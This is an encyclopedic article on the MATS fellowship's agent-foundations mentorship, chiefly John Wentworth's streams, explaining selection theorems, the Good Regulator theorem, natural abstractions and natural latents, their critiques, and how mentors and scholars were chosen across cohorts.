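# MATS mentorship in agent foundations and its effect on research into natural abstractions

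## What MATS is and where agent foundations fits in it

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers for about three months. It began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with large-scale threats to humanity, and is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. Much of its participants' research consists of experiments on existing AI models. A smaller part is in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, world models and optimization are. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, became a MATS mentor in 2022 and trained several groups of newcomers in research based on his own ideas.

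### Alignment and agent foundations

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. Programmers can write down a chess program's goal exactly, but nobody knows how to do that for "look after people's interests". A system that learns from examples may pick up some other aim that fits the examples equally well. This mistake is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system plans better than its makers, they may not get the chance to correct it.

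That description relies on words such as "aim" and "plan", and researchers in agent foundations try to find out what those words mean. MATS's *Agent Foundations* starts from the observation that some systems make consistent decisions and sometimes seek goals in complex ways. The open question is whether mathematics can describe such systems well enough for someone to build an AI agent and prove that it is aligned. Researchers ask when a physical system counts as having a goal. They also ask, if a neural network contains a model of the world, what the pieces of that model are and whether any piece corresponds to what a person means by "tree". Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, remarks that everyday phrasing lets anyone join a discussion of goals and understanding, but its imprecision also makes the questions intractable. Researchers in agent foundations try to restate the questions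 so that a proof or a counterexample could settle them.

In a stream description for MATS, Abram Demski, another foundations researcher, argues that observations of intelligent agents generalize badly, because an intelligent agent can undo a pattern that would otherwise have held. Testing AI systems may therefore not be enough to show that they are safe. Demski grants that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, and he sees the task as keeping track of those assumptions and connecting them rigorously into an argument for safety. MATS presents its Theory track, which now includes agent foundations, as a bet that experiments alone may not answer the hardest questions in the field. The bet could fail, since a theory of ideal agents may have little to do with the networks that companies train. MATS even points applicants for one of its foundations streams to a mostly critical review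 of the theory behind it.

A graduate who wanted to do this work in 2021 or 2022 had few places to go. A mathematics department could teach probability or the theory of computation but would seldom have had a supervisor who applied them to alignment. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on its central problems or methods. Without that agreement, a degree course has little to teach. The MATS organizers thought that plenty of people had the talent but faced practical obstacles, such as having no contacts who could help them find a mentor, no peers to talk to and no secure income.

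Jobs were also scarce. For the following winter, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) listed thirteen possible employers, and only a few of them, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, made agent foundations a main concern. The alternatives were a university post or a grant to work alone. Even in the winter of 2023–24, MATS estimated in its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the whole field of AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, and agent foundations was a small part of that field.

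### From a Stanford project to an independent charity

The first round had a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI. Participants were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks reading from his list and writing a distillation, a clearer and fuller version of existing research. Hubinger then chose who would go on to two months of supervised work. The program had "theory" in its name, and at this stage the organizers did want people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments. Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who ran this round, had earlier organized hackathons and summer research programs for SERI, according to ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $195,000 for the project. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI),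 a charity that handles funds and logistics for research groups.

Wentworth became a mentor in the second round, in summer 2022, which MATS now counts as its first full-scale program. The organizers also listed him as a mentor for winter 2022–23 and, in *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, for summer 2023.

The program was then called SERI ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, usually shortened to SERI MATS. SERI dropped out during 2023. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023), the record of a grant made that June, still describes MATS as SERI's program, but Good Ventures' entry for a November grant names another charity, AI Safety Support, as BERI's partner. By November the program had also become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The ampersand changed the meaning slightly, since theory was now listed beside alignment instead of describing the kind of alignment work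 on offer. By May 2026, when *MATS fellow selection* (2026) appeared, MATS stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The program still included theory after the word was dropped from its name.

MATS became legally independent in 2024. Before then, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, its fiscal sponsor was BERI, a registered charity that received and held money for MATS while it had no legal standing of its own. The separate organization lists its first donations from January 2024, though MATS elsewhere ties its incorporation to that summer's cohort. All three cohorts for which the organizers advertised Wentworth as a mentor started before the change, when the program was newer and more improvised than it is now, with applications three times a year.

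### What the fellowship provides

In the summer of 2022, scholars could earn $6,000 for completing the training and a trial project, and $16,000 more for completing the main program. The organizers covered accommodation, office space and events with other alignment researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, provided the stipends for the next winter's cohort because SERI could not pay them.

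The stipend has since shrunk, while the rest of the package has grown. MATS reports that it cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, after 35% of alumni responding to a survey said they would have taken part unpaid, and that the saving paid for about 18 more scholars. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), the call for applications for the season scheduled for September 28 to December 4, 2026, offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks, with housing, meals and travel, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The computing budget, which is larger than the stipend, matters much less to people proving theorems than to people training and testing models.

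In the early cohorts, mentors usually gave scholars one or two hours a week, plus messages in between, while scholars worked forty. Staff provided some of the other support. In 2023 a Scholar Support team offered coaching and help with stuck projects, and a community manager looked after life in the shared office and housing. Research managers later took over the coaching, and MATS has them meet most scholars and mentors weekly. Much of the remaining support comes from other scholars. In the winter of 2023–24, only 38% of scholars named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program. Wentworth was not a mentor that season and his streams may have differed, but the figure is a reason to look for the influence of housemates and office neighbours as well as mentors.

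### The mentors in agent foundations

MATS divides each cohort into streams, each consisting of one mentor or a small group of mentors and the scholars who work on their agenda. The mentors of the foundations streams shared a taste for mathematics and first principles but disagreed about where to begin.

Wentworth's programme had two main parts. One was the search for selection theorems, which describe the structure a system will have if evolution, training or a market selected it for doing well. The other was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learning from the same world come to use similar high-level concepts.

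Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, ran a stream with the researcher Vivek Hebbar on "consequentialist cognition", roughly, thinking that chooses actions for their results. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, pursues what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen mentored in the summer of 2024. One scholar in that stream, the mathematician Paul Rapoport, worked on natural latents, according to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from each part alone. The idea comes from Wentworth's research, so by 2024 it had reached at least one scholar under a different mentor.

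### One scholar's season

Thomas Larsen joined Wentworth's stream in the summer of 2022. He says on MATS's website that he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty from Kosoy's agenda. He liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered.

Applicants that year first had to answer a separate set of questions written by each mentor. *My SERI MATS Application*, by an applicant whom MATS accepted in 2022, gives an idea of the style, although its questions came from mentors other than Wentworth. Alex Gray asked applicants to choose a danger that future language models might pose, explain how to demonstrate it in a model available at the time, and decide how to spend $10,000 on data for studying it. Another problem started from several programs that could already tell two sets of pictures apart, such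 as huskies and lions. Applicants had to define a further program that did the same using different features, and to make "different features" precise without being given a list of features. This second problem is close to the daily work of agent foundations, where researchers take an intuitive idea and look for a definition that survives scrutiny.

Successful applicants went into online training. The plan for 2022 was four weeks of reading and discussion, starting June 6 and taking about ten hours a week, followed by a two-week "research sprint" with the mentor in July to see whether mentor and participant could work together. Mentors could decide how to use the time. Rohan, who took the training for Wentworth's stream, describes in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program* six weeks of live workshops, held four days a week and mostly about an hour long.

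The main program then ran for eight weeks in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16. Scholars did research full time, shared housing and an office, and went to seminars by visiting researchers. In the next winter's call, the organizers wrote that the mentor normally picks a project's first direction and the scholar is supposed to become more independent as the weeks pass. Larsen spent part of the program writing a detailed overview of different groups' approaches to AI safety, not proving a theorem about abstraction.

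MATS traditionally asks scholars for a written research plan at the midpoint of the season and ends the season with a symposium, where they present their projects to one another and to outside researchers. Scholars whom MATS accepts for the extension phase then receive funding to continue their research. In 2023 the extension lasted four months and required approval from the mentor and a funder; Wentworth's scholars had to win their own grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to take part. It now lasts six to twelve months.

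Larsen came back for the winter cohort, this time under Soares, and continued the work at MIRI. He credits MATS with giving him a much deeper view of the alignment problem and the ability to concentrate on its most important parts. MATS chose to publish that testimonial, so it is poor evidence about the average scholar. But it does describe what a mentor in this field hopes to change, which is the newcomer's idea of what the problem is. Such a change is hard to trace to one person. Larsen, for example, had studied under both Wentworth and Soares within about a year.

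In 2022, the MATS organizers backed many research agendas at once so that the agendas would not all fail for the same reason, and they hoped scholars would grow into researchers with original agendas. But they also preferred scholars to spend their first few months on the mentor's agenda, which could work against that hope. A newcomer without firm views who spends a summer in one researcher's programme may leave with new results, or with that researcher's framing, meaning a view of which problem is central and in which terms to state it. A scholar can gain one without the other, for example by proving something useful about abstraction while thinking the larger programme mistaken, or by adopting Wentworth's whole picture of alignment and adding nothing to it. The foundations streams, and above all Wentworth's, therefore raise two separate questions: whether they produced research on abstraction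 that would otherwise not have existed, and whether they spread one person's framing of the alignment problem.

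## Selection theorems and natural abstractions, the research the cohorts were taught

Wentworth's programme grew out of two puzzles that had nothing to do with AI. He described them in May 2022, shortly before his first scholars began, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. One puzzle concerned E. coli bacteria, which swim toward sugar. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it detects sugar and loses them at a steady rate, so the cell can register whether the concentration is rising. The cell keeps swimming if it is, but if the concentration is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists find it helpful to describe the bacterium as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and acting on the model. But their equations contain only chemical quantities, and they have no method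 for identifying which of those make up the model or the goal.

The other puzzle concerned financial markets, which resemble a single shrewd trader in some ways but not in others. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. People speak of a network as wanting or believing things, but they can inspect only an enormous table of numbers. Wentworth wanted mathematics that would let them derive such descriptions from the numbers.

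### What a selection theorem would prove

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, wanted each theorem to start from a measure of success and a broad class of environments and to derive the make-up of the systems that survive selection. (Wentworth has since called "selection theorems" a bad name.)

He hoped to derive an agent's "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input and output a piece of code has. For an agent, it covers what the parts are, such as a world model or a goal, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts relate to the underlying cells or circuits. A single theorem can cover a small piece of this without mentioning selection. For example, if every system lacking a certain feature provably does worse than some available rival, a process that rewards performance should favour that feature, other things being equal.

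One of Wentworth's suggested starting points was that animals which stay fixed in one place don't usually develop brains. A selection theorist would try to explain, for agents in general, why staying in one place makes a brain not worth having. Wentworth thought such problems suited newcomers, who could approach them in many ways without first reading the whole alignment literature. Newcomers could also take a known theorem, try applying it to a real system and fix it where it failed. He had done this himself with coherence arguments and the Good Regulator theorem. In both cases, the proved result was much weaker than what people claimed it showed.

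### Coherence arguments

Someone who would pay a cent to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and another to swap cocoa for tea can end up three cents poorer with the same tea. People use examples like this to argue that an agent which never wastes resources must maximize expected utility, meaning it acts as if it had scored every outcome and always chose the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. They conclude that capable AI systems will behave as if they had utility functions, because selection works against waste. Even if they are right, the conclusion covers only behaviour, since a giant lookup table could produce the same choices without containing a utility function.

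In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the results people usually cite for this argument and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't involve losing money. "Dutch book" arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats, comes closest, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

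Thornley thinks the argument fails at that assumption, which is called completeness. Suppose a person can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice, but it may well not. In that case, the person has a gap in their preferences rather than a tie. They might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then later trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down. An agent that can foresee the trades and has transitive strict preferences can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference, and doing so prevents anyone from exploiting the gap.

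Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms and argues that trying to avoid exploitation by resolutely sticking to a plan creates other problems. But the book is about what rationality requires, and alignment researchers want to know what training will produce. Training could produce a system that follows Thornley's rule whether or not doing so is rational.

Wentworth had found a different failure in the market puzzle. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The price at which they will then swap Apple for Google depends on the trades they made along the way. If those trades enriched someone who prefers Apple, Apple's price relative to Google's will be higher than if they had enriched someone who prefers Google. So no single utility function over holdings describes the market, even though outsiders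 can't pump money out of it. To repair this, Wentworth allowed several "subagents", each with its own utility function, and required only that no available alternative be better for some of them and worse for none.

Wentworth also concluded that markets were a better model of intelligence than single agents. Nate Soares disputed that conclusion in a 2023 review of Wentworth's research. In the simplest case, Alice vetoes a deal that costs her $1 and gives Bob $3, and Bob vetoes a deal that costs him $1 and gives Alice $3, although the two deals together would make each of them $2 richer. Soares argued that capable traders would accept both deals, or would sign a contract before knowing whom the first deal favoured. By Soares's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during their conversation.

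Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later proved a small result in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). It assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that only the final state of the world has value. Suppose a policy always stays in the current state, even though every other state is within reach. The policy is optimal from every starting point only if all states are equally good, because otherwise it would sometimes stay in a state when it could reach a better one.

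This example answers the old complaint that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards a rock for lying still. The complaint works only if the utility function can reward the behaviour itself, and here it can reward only the end result. But the proof doesn't hold if the agent is unsure what state it is in. The agents also have no memory apart from the state of the world, whereas Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember what it has refused. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute over completeness.

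### Regulators and world models

The Good Regulator theorem seems more informative about what is inside a system. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that keeps some outcome as predictable as possible, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and describes a continuing debate over whether that paper shows what its title claims.

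Conant and Ashby argue by contradiction. Suppose that in some situation the best regulator chooses at random between actions with different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it wasn't the best regulator. Any remaining randomness is between actions with the same outcome and serves no purpose. Once it is removed, the regulator's action depends only on the state of the system. They call this a model.

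In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth said that Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The proof assumes that the regulator already sees the complete state of the system, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output would count as a model. At most, a good regulator behaves as if it works out the state and then acts on it, though it need not do so internally.

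In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary and later receives more data that determines what problem it has to solve. For example, an adviser might study a river in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether the client wants to know about flooding, fishing or irrigation. The adviser has to keep everything that might matter to any of those questions and, if storage is limited, nothing else. Wentworth proves that, with a rich enough set of possible problems, the smallest summary that still allows the best decisions is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first data, so it deserves to be called a model. However, the theorem requires perfect decisions and perfect compression, which trained networks are not guaranteed to achieve.

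In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that Conant and Ashby didn't prove the claim in their title, and cite Wentworth among those who had noticed. They prove a broader result by changing what "model" means. Whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently as new information comes in. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent. This makes the result less useful than Wentworth's version to someone looking inside an AI system for its concept of a person.

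Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They studied agents that can pursue many goals, including chains of subgoals to be reached in order, and showed that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can reconstruct how its environment works. The observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an event happen more than k times in a series of attempts and making it happen at most k times. The observer can then work out the event's probability from the value of k at which the agent switches from one goal to the other.

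The accuracy of the reconstructed probabilities depends on n, the length of the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ, the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If an action leads to some result with probability p, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, if p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. This maximum shrinks as n grows, although the agent can remain ignorant of very rare events.

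The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

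This result is the closest so far to what Wentworth asked for, since it gets from competence to a world model without assuming a particular architecture. Richens and colleagues also cite his post for the problem with the Good Regulator theorem. Their proof requires an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both requirements, though the model recovered from a randomized agent is less accurate. In the 2025 proof, the world model is information contained in the agent's choices, and the agent might not use it to plan. The proof also takes the possible states of the world as given, so it doesn't show which concepts an agent would come up with if nobody supplied them.

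### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's answer to that question is the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose basic claim is that different minds converge on the same concepts. In the AXRP interview he adds that these are mostly the concepts humans use, and that they summarize the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

Soares, who had arrived at a similar hope independently, explains it with a box of gas. Someone with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and unlimited computing power could predict exactly how fast particle number 57 will be moving after a long time. Anyone with less, whether a physics student or a superintelligence, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy. If "tree" and "window" were even roughly like energy in this respect, an AI system would have good reason to use them.

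When Wentworth's first scholars arrived, the mathematics behind the claim about distance was his telephone theorem. As in the children's game, a message passes along a chain, and each link receives only what the previous one passes on. The amount of information about the original message can fall at each step but never rise, and it can't go below zero, so it must level off. Whatever survives over a very long distance therefore passes from link to link almost perfectly. In a spinning gear, information about one atom's jiggling is lost within a short distance, but the speed of rotation can be found from any patch of metal.

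If the hypothesis is true, it would help with ontology identification, the problem of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to the things humans care about. People care about things like their families and the trees in their street, rather than quantum fields. An AI system's internal model might not contain anything recognizable as a family, in which case nobody could direct the system to protect one. If the model does contain roughly the human concept of a family, researchers could search for it, and a mathematical definition of an abstraction would specify what to search for. The hypothesis would also help elsewhere in agent foundations, because the line between an agent and its environment is itself an abstraction that doesn't appear in the underlying physics.

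Wentworth's favourite evidence for natural abstractions is that babies can learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by elimination would take around 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about what a word can refer to. But those expectations might come from the human brain rather than from the world, in which case an AI system might not share them.

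Evidence from neural networks avoids this problem, but it is mixed. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan surveyed it in a March 2023 review of Wentworth's agenda. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, but networks that learned the algebra of groups developed different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

### Natural latents

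Wentworth tried several definitions of an abstraction. One was the information that survives when someone repeatedly erases one part of a system and fills it in again from the rest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) arrived at a simpler version in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which is in the agent's model but not among the observations. Alice wants to be sure her latent can be translated into Bob's terms, whatever terms he uses.

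Alice's latent, L, is natural if it meets two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given L, so L accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that L can be determined from either X1 or X2 alone. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one half doesn't help predict the motion of those in the other.

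The rest follows from a short theorem. Let L be any variable that mediates between X1 and X2, and let L′ be any variable that meets the redundancy condition, so that L′ = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g. Then L determines L′.

To prove it, suppose that L has some particular value. X1 and X2 are then independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are independent as well. But both of them are L′, which means that L′ is independent of itself. Let p be the probability, given L, that L′ has a certain value v. The probability that "L′ = v" and "L′ = v" are both true is obviously p. Because of the independence, it is also p × p. So p = p², and p can only be 0 or 1. Given L, then, one value of L′ is certain and all the others are impossible. (This is the proof for variables with separate possible values, like the outcomes of dice.)

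Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator. Alice's latent meets the redundancy condition, so Bob's latent determines it, and translation is possible. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

Conversely, only natural latents give Alice a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob could choose. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, which mediates because once X1 is known, there is nothing left in X1 for X2 to predict. He could equally use X2. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

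For example, someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, then flips the chosen coin in two batches, X1 and X2. L is the coin's bias. Mediation holds exactly, because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other.

Redundancy depends on batch size. Before any flips, the uncertainty about the bias is one bit. A single flip moves the odds from even to 80:20, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. If each batch is a single flip, the bias is therefore far from being a natural latent. No other variable qualifies exactly either, because the two flips match 68% of the time and so have something in common, but it can't be determined from either flip alone.

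With 100 flips in each batch, an observer can guess the coin that matches the majority. The chance of being wrong is about one in 75 billion, and the remaining uncertainty is less than a ten-billionth of a bit. Dividing the same coin's flips differently has made the bias a natural latent for all practical purposes.

Wentworth and Lorell's version of the theorem allows for such small errors. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then L leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about L′. Their example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails is in the majority in the other, nearly all of it due to coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

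### The criticisms of 2023

This theorem did not exist in such a tidy form when Lang, Jenner and Chan wrote their review, which Lang worked on as a MATS scholar in the winter 2022–23 cohort. They agreed that abstraction was an important subject and that Wentworth had made conceptual progress, but they did not accept his estimate that the core theory was 80% "nailed down".

One objection was that the theorems applied only in the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise at the distance of another galaxy, and most useful concepts are similarly local. Soares had run into the same problem in 2022, when he questioned Wentworth about the theorem. The version he studied needed infinitely many variables, so it could not help define a window, because the world contains only finitely many windows. Soares could not get a version from Wentworth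 that worked for finite cases.

Wentworth conceded the point to both. He told Lang, Jenner and Chan that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months. He told Soares that their discussions had come at a peak in his confidence about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

Wentworth conceded less on the choice of variables. Lang, Jenner and Chan imagined two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The particles' positions share redundant information, since each reveals which side the other particle is on, but their centre of mass and the distance between them share none. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to divide the world in a particular way, because things interact directly only with their neighbours, and an agent's senses won't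 normally mix information from distant regions. One of the three was not convinced, answering that a centre of mass is a perfectly reasonable description. The coin example gives the critics some support, since there too, whether a latent existed depended on the choice of variables.

They also pointed out that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to use information. A cipher can preserve every bit of a message while making it unreadable in practice. Two minds could contain the same information about trees in such different forms that neither could use the other's. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had been his main focus for the previous month.

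The critics' remaining complaints were about how Wentworth worked. He had written that one central claim, that distant parts of the world have low-dimensional summaries, was basically proven, but Lang, Jenner and Chan found that the theorems did not address how many dimensions a summary has. Another proof he had announced turned out to be wrong, and he told them he now thought the result was 80% likely to be false. Nearly two years after announcing a plan to test the hypothesis, he had published no major experiment. Soares liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought he drew large conclusions from mathematics that was only suggestive.

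Wentworth admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" about the low-dimensional claim but defended the rest. He argued that adding rigour to the wrong definition wastes effort, and that academics learn to put making their work defensible ahead of finding things out. He had run small experiments the previous summer on networks that read handwritten digits, but he did not yet trust that he knew what he was measuring. That may be a sensible way for one researcher to explore, but it is harder on students, who must work out from informal posts which statements are theorems and which are hunches. About a year and a half passed before Lang, Jenner and Chan became the first to fully formalize the telephone theorem.

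### What the 2025 paper settled

*Natural Latents* deals with the objection about infinity. Two observations are enough, and the error bound gives "approximately" an exact meaning. The proofs are short and complete and need no notion of distance. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, but grouping them into a few large batches usually solves this, as it did for the coin.

How to choose the variables remains an open question. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2, an assumption they call crucial. They also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about those observations, although an AI system might be of interest because it predicts better than people do. Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if two parts of a system share a quantity that can be determined with certainty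 from either part, and the parts are otherwise unrelated.

The theorem also doesn't solve the cipher problem. It guarantees that some function turns Bob's latent into Alice's, but computing that function might take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem doesn't directly address whether real minds use natural latents either. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they would, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the two observations, and a system with limited capacity should tend to use small summaries. They offer this as intuition, not proof. The paper's only numerical test is the coin calculation, so experiments are still needed to determine whether a trained network's concept of a tree is a natural latent.

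## How mentors and scholars were chosen and matched

In 2022, few people besides Wentworth were working on selection theorems and natural abstractions. MATS partly determined how many newcomers joined him, because it controlled who could be a mentor, how applicants reached mentors and who had money to continue afterwards. Mentors made most of these decisions in the early cohorts. By 2026, MATS staff and AI models were screening out most applicants before mentors made their selections.

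### Intake in 2022

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* announced six mentors for that summer: Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS counts seven mentors and 31 scholars in the eventual cohort. Applicants could apply to as many mentors as they liked. The organizers had asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise, and there was no common exam.

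This suited agent foundations because a mentor who cared about turning vague ideas into definitions could test for that skill, even in applicants who had never trained a neural network. The organizers wanted people with some technical research experience, which could be in mathematics, physics, neuroscience or machine learning. Hard questions on one researcher's favourite problems probably also put off anyone who didn't already like that researcher's ideas.

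Mentors could deviate from the standard plan of online reading followed by a trial sprint. The organizers called the program "mentor-centered", promised to be very flexible about how each stream ran, and let mentors leave at any time.

After the two months in Berkeley, the organizers offered promising scholars more funding at the mentor's discretion. The same mentor could therefore set the entrance questions, judge the trial, supervise the project and decide whether it continued.

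The next winter's call, *SERI MATS Program*, offered a way around this by letting applicants propose research unrelated to any mentor's agenda, though the organizers warned that this route would probably be more selective. They also advised that one strong application might be better than moderate applications to several streams, which encouraged people to commit to one mentor's ideas early.

### Two aims that pull apart

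The 2022 announcement included a theory of change, an explanation of how the program's activities should lead to its goal. One aim was to support many agendas to "decorrelate failure". Suppose seven agendas each have a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If all seven depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as low as 10%.

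The organizers also wanted newcomers to start on an established mentor's agenda. They believed that people learn to do alignment theory fastest by working one-to-one with a mentor, and that many would do worse with only a reading list. Scholars might also help the mentor as research assistants, which mattered because the organizers considered mentors' time their scarcest resource. To protect that time, they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

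Assigning another scholar to an existing agenda may raise that agenda's chance of success, but it doesn't add an independent approach. If the agenda rests on a mistake, everyone in the stream is likely to share it.

The organizers' solution was to pursue the aims in sequence. Scholars would spend a few months on the mentor's agenda, then move on to their own and eventually mentor others. But the whole 2022 program, from the first reading to the last day in Berkeley, lasted a little over three months. A scholar could spend all of it on the mentor's agenda and then need the mentor's approval for more funding. This arrangement could encourage deference, although a scholar with no ideas yet might reasonably prefer it to choosing a problem alone.

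With little variety to be expected inside a stream, the variety of MATS's research depended mostly on its choice of mentors.

### The mentors, cohort by cohort

Foundations mentors in the table are those whose streams were mainly about the theory of agents, goals or abstraction. The table leaves out borderline cases, such as Andrew Critch in winter 2022–23 and the Alignment Research Center in 2026. A dash marks an unknown.

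| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Foundations mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | Wentworth |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Wentworth, Soares, Hebbar, Kosoy |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Wentworth, Hebbar |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 (23 named) | Kosoy |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | Benson-Tilsen, Sahil K, Libkind |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | – |
| Winter 2026 | – | 46 confirmed by July 2025 | none among the 46 |
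| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Demski, Ngo |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | Demski, probably Ngo |

Wentworth probably stopped mentoring after summer 2023. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists 23 mentors for the following winter, and he isn't among them. The only agent foundations mentor that winter was Vanessa Kosoy, who joined at the last moment.

The evidence for summer 2024 is weaker. That May, MATS's website listed 24 mentors in six tracks. Wentworth was not among them, and no track was devoted to agent foundations. But the cohort eventually had about 40 mentors, and the list left out three people who ran agent foundations streams. One was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose scholar worked on natural latents. The others, according to MATS's page *Matthew Farr*, were Sahil K, formerly of MIRI, and Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute, who mentored Farr together. Wentworth could therefore have been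 a mentor that summer without appearing on the May list.

MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, from July 2025, lists the 46 mentors confirmed by then for winter 2026. Wentworth isn't there either, but Thomas Larsen, his scholar in 2022, is. So at least one member of Wentworth's stream had become a mentor, an outcome hoped for in the 2022 theory of change. The same page describes a summer 2025 track on modeling optimal agents and how they interact, so agent foundations may have been part of that season's program too.

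### Why foundations became a smaller share

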